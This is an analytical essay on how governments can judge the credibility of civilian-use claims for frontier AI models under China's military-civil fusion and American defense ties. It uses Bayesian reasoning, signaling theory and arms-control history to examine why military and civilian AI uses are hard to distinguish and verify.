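# Military-civil fusion and the credibility of civilian-use claims for frontier AI

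## Civilian-use claims and military-civil fusion

A civilian-use claim is a statement by a state or a developer that an AI model is made or used for non-military purposes. Companies and officials in both the United States and China make such claims about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and each side has reasons to doubt the other's claims. American officials usually cite military-civil fusion, China's state strategy of joining civilian and defense research, industry and resources. Chinese officials can point to the contracts that American AI laboratories hold with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025).

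The Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, gives technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo also alleged that Alibaba passes customer data, including payment records, to the Chinese authorities and to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In November 2025, Alibaba told the news agency AFP that the report was "completely false", according to SpaceDaily's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). The Financial Times could not independently confirm the allegations, so outside readers had little evidence beyond the accusation and the denial.

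Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, sells it as a general commercial product, and its customers have included the US military. The company claims that certain uses are off limits. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which draws on Western press reports, American forces used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and Anthropic would not lift its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 the US administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

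Frontier models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, so a listener judging either company's statement will consider the company's connections as well as the product. A structural tie is a lasting link between a developer and a military, such as a contract, ownership, a subsidiary, shared staff or a legal duty to assist. Anthropic openly had such a tie, and the White House memo alleged that Alibaba had one, which Alibaba denies. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight than it would get if the speaker had no military ties.

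Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from the word "civilian". A developer who uses it may be describing the purpose it built a model for, the people who use the model now, or the people who will use it later. These can differ, as they already have with drones. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission on China, points out that both sides in Ukraine have flown Chinese drones, many of them sold mainly for commercial purposes. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command has also reportedly trained for urban warfare with the RoboMaster S1, a small ground robot from the Chinese company DJI. If DJI were to state that it built the robot for civilians, the statement could be true without establishing who uses it.

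Alibaba's denial concerns what the company does now, so it would remain true even if the PLA became a customer next year. Anthropic's limits also apply to the future, but they cover only two uses and last only as long as the company is willing and able to keep them. A claim about future use is a promise or a forecast, so inspecting the current model cannot confirm it. Rival governments care most about this kind of claim, and structural ties weaken it more than they weaken the other two, because a contract or a legal duty can later turn a civilian product into a military one.

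### The strategy and its instruments

The idea behind military-civil fusion is older than the name. Party leaders still invoke "military-civil unity", which dates to Mao Zedong's time, and earlier governments pursued "military-civil integration" to bring the civilian and defense economies closer. By Kania's account, that policy had largely stalled. Coordination at the top was weak, the defense industry admitted few newcomers, and institutions did not share resources.

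Xi Jinping has overseen a new phase of military-civil fusion since 2013, and Singh (2026), in *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, dates its elevation to a national strategy to 2015. In 2016 the Communist Party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the PLA) jointly issued an opinion on developing the economy and national defense together. In 2017 a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion met for the first time, with Xi as its director, and provinces and municipalities set up similar bodies. That October the Party wrote fusion into its constitution. The authorities reportedly issued a strategy outline in 2018 but had not published it in full when Kania testified five years later, and foreign analysts have had to reconstruct much of the plan from related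 information.

The stated aim of military-civil fusion is an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", in which civilian and military development feed each other. Planners want data, capital and people to move between the two sides, as well as equipment. The reasoning also applies outside China. Commercial firms now lead in many of the technologies that armies want, and a military that can draw only on its traditional suppliers will fall behind. For AI in particular, Singh identifies three expected gains: the PLA can adapt existing civilian technology faster than it could develop its own, it pays less because a large civilian market has already borne much of the cost, and it gains private firms and civilian universities as suppliers. China's national AI plan of 2017, which well predates the current generation of language models, called explicitly for coordinated civilian and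 military development, with command decisions, wargaming and defense equipment among the intended applications.

Funding is the most visible instrument of military-civil fusion. Between about 2016 and 2020, provinces and cities across China launched funds for it, with announced sums in the tens of billions of yuan. The initial round of one 2016 fund reportedly involved 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion). Kania cautions that announced sums may not match actual investment. Local governments also built industrial parks and "innovation demonstration" zones to put scientists, companies and military buyers near one another. Hainan's zone concentrates on deep-sea technology. An industry alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, has grown to about 600 members.

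Other measures were meant to make selling to the PLA faster and more transparent. In 2015 the PLA's equipment department opened a website that lists what the military wants to buy. Officials later cut the number of certificates a supplier needs from four to three. In 2017 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm created a small rapid-response unit, based at first in Shenzhen, to find commercial technology and put it to military use on short deadlines. Plans issued in 2018 and 2019 aimed to remove conflicts between military and civilian technical standards so that resources could move between the two sectors without rework. Nearly all of these measures are inducements that make military business easier or more profitable for companies that want it.

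The official vocabulary has shifted. "Integrated national strategic system and capabilities" began as a description of fusion's purpose, and Xi has since used it as a heading in its own right, for instance before the PLA's delegates to the national legislature in March 2023. The passage that Kania quotes from the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2021 to 2025, uses the terms military-civil "collaboration" and "planning" for AI and other fields, without the word fusion. This shift should not be read as a change of policy, because Kania and Singh both treat the newer phrase as the name of fusion's goal, and neither suggests that Beijing has given up the project. But because the vocabulary has changed, the absence of "military-civil fusion" from a company's recent documents is weak evidence that the company is not involved in it.

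### How far fusion reaches

On one of two competing views, military-civil fusion binds every Chinese firm. Fortune (2026) describes a policy under which Beijing "mandates private-sector collaboration" with the armed forces, and concludes that the Pentagon could in theory justify placing almost any Chinese company with a US presence on its public list of Chinese military companies. If this is right, a Chinese developer's denial of military links is close to worthless, because honest and dishonest firms are under the same obligation to collaborate.

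Participation in military-civil fusion appears much patchier in practice. Chinese experts estimated that only about 2% of the country's private high-technology enterprises took part in defense projects as of 2019, mostly in supporting roles. Around 1,000 private firms held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and around 2,300 held a similar permit for equipment manufacturing in 2018. Kania, who cites these figures, calls the strategy "incomplete and aspirational" and finds more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms production. Chinese scholars who study the strategy complain of institutional obstacles and a defense market that remains too closed. Officials and companies attach the fusion label to projects that have little to do with it because the label attracts support. Concern about corruption led the authorities to begin a joint inspection of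 the military industry in 2022. Proposals for a dedicated law on military-civil fusion, first raised in 2012 and again in 2018, appear to have made no progress.

Kania considers it "certainly feasible" that the party-state could force a company to transfer technology to the PLA, and Chinese laws already require support for the military. But she doubts that systematic coercion could work, and finds that policy has relied mainly on incentives.

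The 2% figure deserves limited weight here because it predates the boom in large language models and averages over every kind of private high-technology firm, and Kania herself thinks participation has risen since. A few important suppliers can also matter more than thousands of minor ones, and frontier AI developers are few and unusually useful. PLA procurement records from 2023 and 2024 also show a steady flow of AI contracts to universities and research institutes. Even so, the low estimate seriously weakens the claim that every Chinese firm is, in practice, a military firm. Many companies that deny working for the PLA today are probably telling the truth, but even a truthful denial seems to offer very little assurance that a company could refuse such work in the future, given the state's power to compel it.

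The United States has also pursued civil-military integration since the 1990s, when the Pentagon began to favor commercial products and standards over purely military ones. The PLA's rapid-response unit in Shenzhen was probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and Kania observes that parts of the Chinese strategy openly emulate American initiatives. She considers the Chinese version far more ambitious and systematic, but her recommendations to Congress include expanding the Defense Innovation Unit and increasing private capital for dual-use technology. Asia Times describes a paradox in which each country penalizes or distrusts the other's technology companies while relying more heavily on its own for military advantage.

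### Where declarations could be exchanged

A civilian-use claim becomes a declaration when a state or developer makes it formally to other states. Until recently, Washington and Beijing had no regular forum on AI for making such declarations. On September 26, 2026, at the close of Xi's state visit to Washington, China published a list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list included a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had already met for a first round of talks shortly before the summit. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

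The White House announced the same arrangement in nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese list, however, says "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small, but a declaration that a system is "civilian" would require much closer agreement on terms than the two governments reached on what to call the technology.

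In November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed to establish what BigGo Finance called "minimum guardrails" for AI (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, as Udinmwen also noted (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans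 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These are confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce each other's suspicion without binding limits on arms. The published terms of the September dialogue contain no commitment to declare what any model is for, but the question would probably come up before long once the channels were in use. A pledge about "military decisions" assumes there is some way to tell which decisions and which systems are military. The incident channel would raise the question more directly if, for example, an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese government network. Washington would probably say that a commercial system had malfunctioned, and officials in Beijing would have to decide how far to believe it, knowing that the same company might also sell to the Pentagon.

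## How a rival weighs a claim that a model is civilian

An official in Beijing who is told that an American commercial AI system has malfunctioned is in much the same position as an official in Washington who reads Alibaba's denial. Each has a statement from an interested party and few ways to check it. Officials tend to say simply that the other side cannot be trusted, but this complaint combines four doubts: the developer may be lying, it may not know what its customers do with the model, its government may overrule it, or it may change its mind later. A developer could prove that it was not lying and still leave a rival with good grounds for caution, because the other three doubts do not depend on dishonesty.

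### Four reasons for doubt

A developer's claim that its model is civilian is weak evidence if the developer would gain from being believed even when the claim was false. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve and often have reasons to misstate it, so talk alone may fail to settle a dispute. Talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the economics of costless statements, give the example of a worker who tells an employer how able she is. If she would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, the employer can believe her, because lying would only hurt her. If she wants the more demanding job whatever her ability because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Most developers who make civilian-use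 claims are probably in a similar position to the worker who wants the higher pay, since a civilian reputation helps them with foreign customers and regulators whether or not they have earned it.

A separate problem is that a developer may not know who the final user is if it sells through resellers or releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run themselves). The US State Department's page *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* (2020) alleged that the Chinese Communist Party exploits private firms and universities to build the PLA's future systems, "often without their knowledge or consent". On that account, the fault lies largely with the Party rather than the firms. American developers can be equally unaware, as Anthropic was of how US forces used Claude in Iran.

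A government may also overrule an honest, well-informed developer. China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies insist on this help, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Intelligence work is narrower than military work, and the wording leaves the extent of the duty unclear. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court noted duties of this kind when it upheld a law that barred TikTok from the United States unless the app escaped Chinese control. The justices did not require proof of past abuse. Their concern about user data held "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance", TikTok's parent company (quoted in the Carolina Journal, *Supreme Court upholds federal TikTok ban taking effect Sunday*).

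Finally, a developer that is free to keep its word may decide not to. Fearon calls the general problem a commitment problem. Two sides can both want a bargain and fail to reach it because one of them would later have a reason to break it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, describes a related "type shift" problem. Officials leave office, and those who stay may come to want different things, so a truthful signal can become a poor guide to later conduct. Companies have the same turnover, and their investors may not want to pass up a large defense contract.

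A rival may doubt a civilian-use claim because the developer could be lying, could be unaware of military use, or could later face demands from its own government. A full and honest record of the developer's customers would help with the first two doubts, but it would not show what a ministry might demand next year. A government that declines to rely on the claim is therefore not necessarily accusing the developer of lying.

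### What a claim adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. A rival takes the odds it gave before the evidence arrived and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an essay for the CIA's in-house journal, Zlotnick writes this as R = P × L, where P is the prior odds, L the likelihood ratio and R the revised odds. If foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and news of a deployment doubles the odds of war.

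For a civilian-use claim, the rule becomes:

P(C | s) / P(M | s) = [P(C) / P(M)] × [P(s | C) / P(s | M)]

C means that the developer is civilian, so no military uses its model today, and M means that it is military-linked, so a military does. The statement that the model is civilian is s, and P(s | C) is the chance that a civilian developer would make it. How much a rival learns from the claim depends entirely on the ratio of P(s | C) to P(s | M). A rival learns nothing from a claim that both kinds of developer would make equally often, even when it is sincere.

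Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of civilian developers and 80% of military-linked developers would claim to be civilian. Nobody has measured the actual rates. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. If a rival initially thought there was a 50% chance that a developer was civilian, the claim would raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.19 to 1, or about 54%. A rival who started at 20% would end at about 23%.

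The 80% can include both developers who lie and developers who sincerely do not know who uses their models. The arithmetic is the same for both, which is another reason not to read discounting as an accusation. Structural ties, such as a contract or a military shareholder, mainly affect the starting belief. A listener who knows of one might begin at 20% instead of 50%. Two governments can therefore apply the same rule correctly to the same claim and end up thirty points apart.

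A check makes the same civilian-use claim more credible because fewer military-linked developers can get away with making it. Suppose that an inspection would expose most false claims, so that only 10% of military-linked developers would still make the claim and pass. The likelihood ratio then rises to 9.5, which moves a rival's belief that the model is civilian from 50% to about 90%, or from 20% to about 70%. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can bring evidence for or against.

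It is uncertain whether any real check could cut the 80% that far. That depends partly on distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use) and integration (how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use it). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes these two dimensions of dual-use technology from earlier work on arms control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices attached to computing hardware that might support a claim that nominally civilian machines are not doing risky military work.

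The percentages are invented and may look more precise than they are, but the main result is not very sensitive to them. If 99% of civilian developers and 70% of military-linked developers would claim that their model is civilian, a 50% belief that it is civilian still rises only to about 59%. An unchecked claim adds little as long as most military-linked developers would make it too. Zlotnick reports that critics of the method also complained of false precision, saying that analysts would never agree on the right value for L. Its defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much when they argue in words, and that numbers only make the disagreement explicit.

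### When a true claim goes out of date

A true claim can become false later through conversion, which means turning a civilian model or service to military use. If a rival believes today with probability b that the developer is civilian, and the chance of conversion each year is q, the rival's belief after n years is b × (1 − q)^n. With q at 20%, a 90% belief falls to about 72% after one year, 58% after two and 46% after three. A perfect inspection on the first day would barely help, since even complete certainty would fall to 51% after three years.

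Structural ties therefore matter even when today's claim is true, because they raise q, the yearly chance that the model is converted to military use. If a developer without such ties had a q of 5%, the rival's 90% belief that the model is civilian would still be about 78% after three years. The formula assumes a steady risk, no return to civilian use and no news in the meantime. The steady risk is the least realistic assumption, because conversion seems more likely to happen suddenly during a crisis, when the rival would have most to lose from being wrong.

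In the summer of 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders publicly assured the world that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. American photographs later confirmed missiles there that could reach deep into the United States. Zlotnick writes that, whatever an analyst thought of the Soviet leaders' honor, no government's assurances are "a commitment for all eternity", because governments reconsider their decisions. An assurance therefore loses value as evidence over time, and an analyst has to recheck it periodically.

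Patell and Guest model a state that sends an honest signal of restraint but whose intentions may turn aggressive, with probability p, before it gains a decisive advantage. Its rival can fight early and accept a loss of c, or wait and risk a loss of V. Waiting makes sense only if p is no greater than c/V. Their model is about preventive war, but the same comparison applies to milder precautions such as export controls. If misplaced trust would harm a rival ten times as much as precautions would, the rival should accept at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The 90% belief in the example barely meets that threshold on the first day and fails it well before the end of the first year.

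A rival can therefore reasonably think a claim is probably true and still take precautions. Patell and Guest also see some value in continuing diplomacy, because each exchange gives new, though noisy, evidence about current aims.

### How discounting goes wrong

One common mistake is to count the same military tie more than once. Suppose that a report of a defense contract is three times as likely to appear if a developer is military-linked as if it is civilian. One such report should lower a rival's confidence that the developer is civilian from 50% to 25%. If a think tank then cites the report and a legislator cites the think tank, a rival that treats all three as separate evidence will fall below 4%, even though they all trace back to one contract. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services weigh testimony, uses an example to explain why independence matters. If two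 people who have never communicated both guess the same seven-digit number, the match is strong evidence even though neither trusts the guess, but it is worthless if both were recalling the number of a local taxi company.

American intelligence agencies counted the same evidence more than once before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, found that nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from a single fabricator, code-named Curveball. It also warned that daily reports from one source can look like mounting confirmation. A rival would make a subtler version of this mistake if it put the chance that a model is civilian at 20% because the firm has military ties, raised it to 23% on the firm's claim, and then lowered it again because of the same ties.

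Another mistake is to treat every firm in a country alike. According to *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the targets of Chinese espionage responded to the 2017 law by scrutinizing all Chinese citizens and companies. Starting from the same assumption about every firm is defensible when judging the risk that Beijing will overrule one, since the legal duty applies to them all. It is much harder to defend when judging which firms work for the PLA now, because Kania's figures show few private firms in defense projects. The House Select Committee on China (2025) was somewhat more selective when it asked the Pentagon to add a set of firms, including makers of large AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies, a request that evidence can support or refute for each firm. The Supreme Court likewise stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow.

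Chinese analysts can make the same error about American firms. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. They warn that rivals may believe laboratories and the state are closely linked even where those links are limited.

The worst mistake is to treat both silence and denial as evidence of guilt. Most US agencies believed that Iraq wanted a batch of high-strength aluminum tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and their dimensions and material matched those of tubes in conventional rockets that it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called the explanation a "cover story". Investigators concluded after the war that rockets were the best explanation. Iraq was claiming a military use, but a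 developer claiming a civilian one might face the same kind of reasoning. The WMD Commission blamed analysts for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden into a presumption that "almost could not be disproved". It did not blame them for their initial suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden programs before.

Under Bayes' rule, a denial of military ties and silence cannot both make those ties more likely. If one raises the probability, the other must lower it. In the unchecked example, 5% of civilian developers and 20% of military-linked ones stay silent. For a listener who starts with a 50% belief that a developer is civilian, silence should lower that belief to 20% and a claim should raise it to 54%. The listener expects a claim 87.5% of the time and silence 12.5% of the time, and the two later beliefs, weighted by those chances, average to 50%. With any figures, the weighted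 average equals the starting belief. Alibaba would probably have called the White House memo false whether or not it was, so its denial should barely change a listener's belief and shouldn't be counted as a sign of concealment.

A rival convinced that a company serves the PLA or the Pentagon could dismiss even a sound inspection that found no military use. Zlotnick observes that analysts judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, and suggests that some may have doubted Cuban refugees' sightings of missiles because they thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish. In that case the bias led to too little suspicion of Moscow, but it could also make a rival too suspicious of a civilian claim.

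### The honest developer's incentive to declare

Over-discounting also changes what developers choose to say. In the unchecked example, a careful listener who starts at 50% moves to 54% if an honest firm speaks and 20% if it keeps quiet, so the firm has a reason to speak. If the listener treats both speech and silence as signs of guilt and settles on 20% either way, that reason disappears. The drawbacks of declaring remain, such as disclosing customers or answering later for a use the firm did not foresee. Farrell and Rabin describe the extreme case as a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the listener is therefore right to ignore it.

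They doubt that people who share a language behave this way. Listeners usually start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them believed. Developers also address customers, employees and domestic courts, so they will not stop making civilian-use claims because a foreign ministry ignores them. The claims are more likely to get worse. A company that expects no credit abroad for precision has little reason to offer more than a broad assurance, which a military-linked competitor can easily copy.

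If a rival will treat a developer as military whatever the developer does, turning down a defense contract loses the developer revenue and gains it no trust abroad. Some firms that would have stayed civilian may therefore take such contracts, and the rival will see this as proof that its suspicion was correct.

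## Why civilian and military uses of AI models are hard to tell apart

An inspection makes a civilian-use claim more credible only if the inspectors would recognize military use. They can usually tell a battleship from a freighter by its heavy armor and large guns, but they often could not tell military use of an AI model from civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to explain why this is so much harder for some dual-use technologies than for others. The paper is about arms-control treaties, but a government deciding whether to believe a foreign developer has the same two difficulties. It needs enough information to catch a false claim, and the other side has to be willing to reveal that information.

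### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes: how different the military and civilian versions look, whether engineers develop them separately, whether their owners deploy them in different patterns, and how long conversion takes. Slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice. When a technology scores low on these attributes, a government has to spend more on intelligence or ask for closer inspections to catch a violation.

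Integration, which tends to be higher for cheap technologies with many uses, determines how much sensitive information those inspections reveal. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might also learn how many military drones the factories could produce in a war, which buildings to bomb, and how a commercial manufacturer designs its power systems. Even a government that was complying with the ban would have good reason to refuse an inspection.

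Together, the two dimensions produce four situations:

| | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: violations are easy to spot and monitoring reveals little else. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Detection problem: inspectors need close access, but states can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Disclosure problem: inspections are risky, but states can often watch from outside or limit access. Example: warships | Dead zone: inspectors need close access, and it reveals too much for states to grant it. Example: cyber weapons |

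Nuclear technology shows that verification can be possible even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, yet states accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried beforehand that Moscow would use the inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They mentioned no risk to the rest of the country's defenses, and they recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

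Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of military use would probably lie deep in a system's code, so a rival would need access to the code to find it. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that governments are likely to refuse, fearing that even limited access would expose other weapons or products.

### What the treaty record can support

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe classified every technology they found that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. Five changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. For each episode, they graded the technology, then searched treaties, negotiating records and internal government papers for signs that detection or disclosure had limited the options. By their grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are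 neutral.

The absence of any contrary case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vaynman and Volpe graded the cases themselves and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. For motor vehicles, they list no agreement and no serious consideration of one, so it is hard to know whether talks would have failed. States did agree on a treaty covering modern biotechnology, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no verification system. States considered limits and failed to agree in the other three cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and spacecraft since 1970.

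Applying these results to AI requires an extra inference, because the study excludes technologies that cannot be weapons or weapon platforms by themselves. The exclusions cover components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and methods of manufacture. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports would probably fall under one of these exclusions, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look better supported than it was. Most are widely used, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and no treaty limits them, which fits the theory, but states had little to gain from limiting them anyway.

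The forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation from weapons to a kind of technology that the study left out. The reasoning about detection and disclosure seems to apply to AI well enough, since it doesn't depend on whether the inspected technology is a weapon, but the count of failed treaties is much less applicable.

### Rockets that grew apart

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American reconnaissance satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but analysts could not distinguish the space program from the missile force. According to a 1962 US intelligence estimate, the two used "the same boosters and launching facilities". The United States therefore asked to inspect civilian launch sites as well as missile bases, but the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed.

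Over the next several years, the two kinds of rocket began to look different. Soviet engineers built larger space launchers to lift heavier payloads, kept them on liquid fuel, and launched them from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. The military moved its missiles from similar-looking launch pads into hardened silos, and later onto mobile launchers. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. In the SALT negotiations of the 1970s, which set limits on long-range missiles, Washington stopped asking for inspections.

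Other scholars argue that SALT succeeded because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, their nuclear forces had become roughly equal, and satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that all this made agreement more attractive or easier to monitor. But they note that in the 1971 estimate, American analysts attributed their clearer picture to the new boosters and launch sites, and said little about better satellites. This is good evidence that the dual-use problem had faded, though it cannot show how much that mattered compared with the politics.

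Missiles and space launchers became different machines because a missile has to survive an attack and a launcher has to lift heavy loads. Neither government seems to have separated them to reassure the other. It is far from clear that different requirements will separate military and civilian AI models in the same way, since a general and a business executive both want a model that reasons well and follows instructions.

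### The Space Shuttle

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart over the same period. In the 1960s, American analysts could distinguish scientific satellites from ones that might carry strategic weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no verification provisions, and American officials were content to rely on US intelligence. By the 1970s, satellites could do both military and peaceful work from similar orbits. New spacecraft could also maneuver close to other objects and dock with them, an ability that could be used to repair a satellite or to sabotage it.

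Soviet forces tested anti-satellite weapons between 1968 and 1971 and again from 1976, and President Carter proposed limits in March 1977. Three rounds of talks followed, in Helsinki in June 1978, Bern in early 1979 and Vienna that spring, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Space Shuttle had not yet flown, but NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* (1978) mentioned a belief that the Soviets were watching its progress closely.

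Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Soviets feared that the United States could use it to attack satellites, or even to drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. American officials regarded the Shuttle as civilian and refused, saying it would never serve as an anti-satellite weapon. They then struggled to find any way for the Soviets to verify this.

The American claim was about future use and may well have been sincere, but Soviet officials were worried about what the Shuttle would be able to do. A tour of the spacecraft would not have settled the matter, because it would only have confirmed that the Shuttle could maneuver up to another object in orbit, which it also needed to do for civilian missions. American officials had similar suspicions of Soviet satellites and, later, of the Mir space station, which the CIA thought would be a cover for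 military research.

Technology was probably not the only obstacle. In May 1979 the US Secretary of State told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna talks were making progress and might produce an agreement by the coming summit, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1979). The two delegations had begun a joint draft. That month Buchheim (1979), who led the American delegation for most of the talks, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* on possible differences over which acts a treaty should prohibit. The Vienna round ended in June so that both sides could consult at home, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended the improvement in relations between them.

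Vaynman and Volpe argue that disputes over how to distinguish weapons from peaceful spacecraft had stalled the talks well before the invasion. The hopeful message of May is a reason to doubt that the Shuttle alone would have ended the talks, although diplomats tend to sound hopeful before a summit.

The problem outlasted the Carter administration. In August 1981 Moscow proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo to the US national security adviser, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle *Columbia*'s performance may have prompted the proposal. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It acknowledged that inspections might help, but considered the information they would disclose an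 unacceptable risk. Another round of talks failed later in the decade, while the two governments were agreeing on elaborate inspections for missiles.

### A model's path from training to use

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework to foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, argues that how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart varies a good deal between a model's raw inputs and its final deployment.

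AI models are built from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms reveal very little about a model's purpose. The broad principles behind the algorithms are widely known, and the trained model is a set of numbers in a file small enough that moving it is hard to detect. Hickey considers computing power a slightly better indicator, because a large training run uses a lot of electricity and water and gives off heat that satellites and sensors might pick up. But an outsider who detects the run still doesn't know what the model is for, since the same processors could be modeling the climate or simulating a military campaign.

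Hickey expects the capabilities that models gain in training to become harder to classify as civilian or military as models improve. Long-term planning is useful for both military strategy and running a company, and a model that assists with medical diagnosis could help treat battlefield casualties. Outsiders are also less sure what a foreign model can do than how far a foreign missile can fly. Companies often test civilian uses openly, while militaries usually test theirs in secret.

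Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart once someone builds the model into a working system. Hickey rates the distinguishability of hardware as high and of software as medium. In 2009, for example, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defense system, which would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. Its physical limits made it easier to believe that Washington's real concern was Iran. More general software could weaken such signals by learning to track other types of missile, although the system would probably still need new hardware to stop them. A chatbot that drafts reports has no comparable physical limits, and whether it counts as civilian depends on who is using it.

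At the deployment stage, Hickey considers how specialized military and civilian models are and how much civilian progress spills over into military capability. If an x percent gain in civilian capability brings a y percent gain in military capability, a ratio y/x near 1 means the two are closely tied and hard to distinguish. Drones lower the ratio because they often need small models that run on board without waiting for a response from a distant data center. Military planning and weapons research may not have this constraint, so the best commercial model could also be the best military model for those tasks.

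### Why conversion is quick

Developers build a foundation model in two main steps. Pre-training, which is very expensive, gives the model broad knowledge from vast amounts of data. Fine-tuning, which costs less, then adjusts the model with a much smaller and more specialized dataset. Hickey gives the example of a model that learns to recognize objects during pre-training and, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, can detect important movements of an adversary's missiles.

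A military that starts from a finished civilian model gets pre-training, the expensive step, for free or for the price of a license. Fine-tuning is cheap and quick, so outsiders have little time to notice it, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe associate with fast conversion. The fine-tuning data would reveal much more about the user's purpose than the pre-training data, but a military has strong reasons to keep its fine-tuning data secret.

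Open-weight models are even easier to convert to military use, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it and remove the developer's safety restrictions. The developer of a closed model can monitor for forbidden uses and block some of them.

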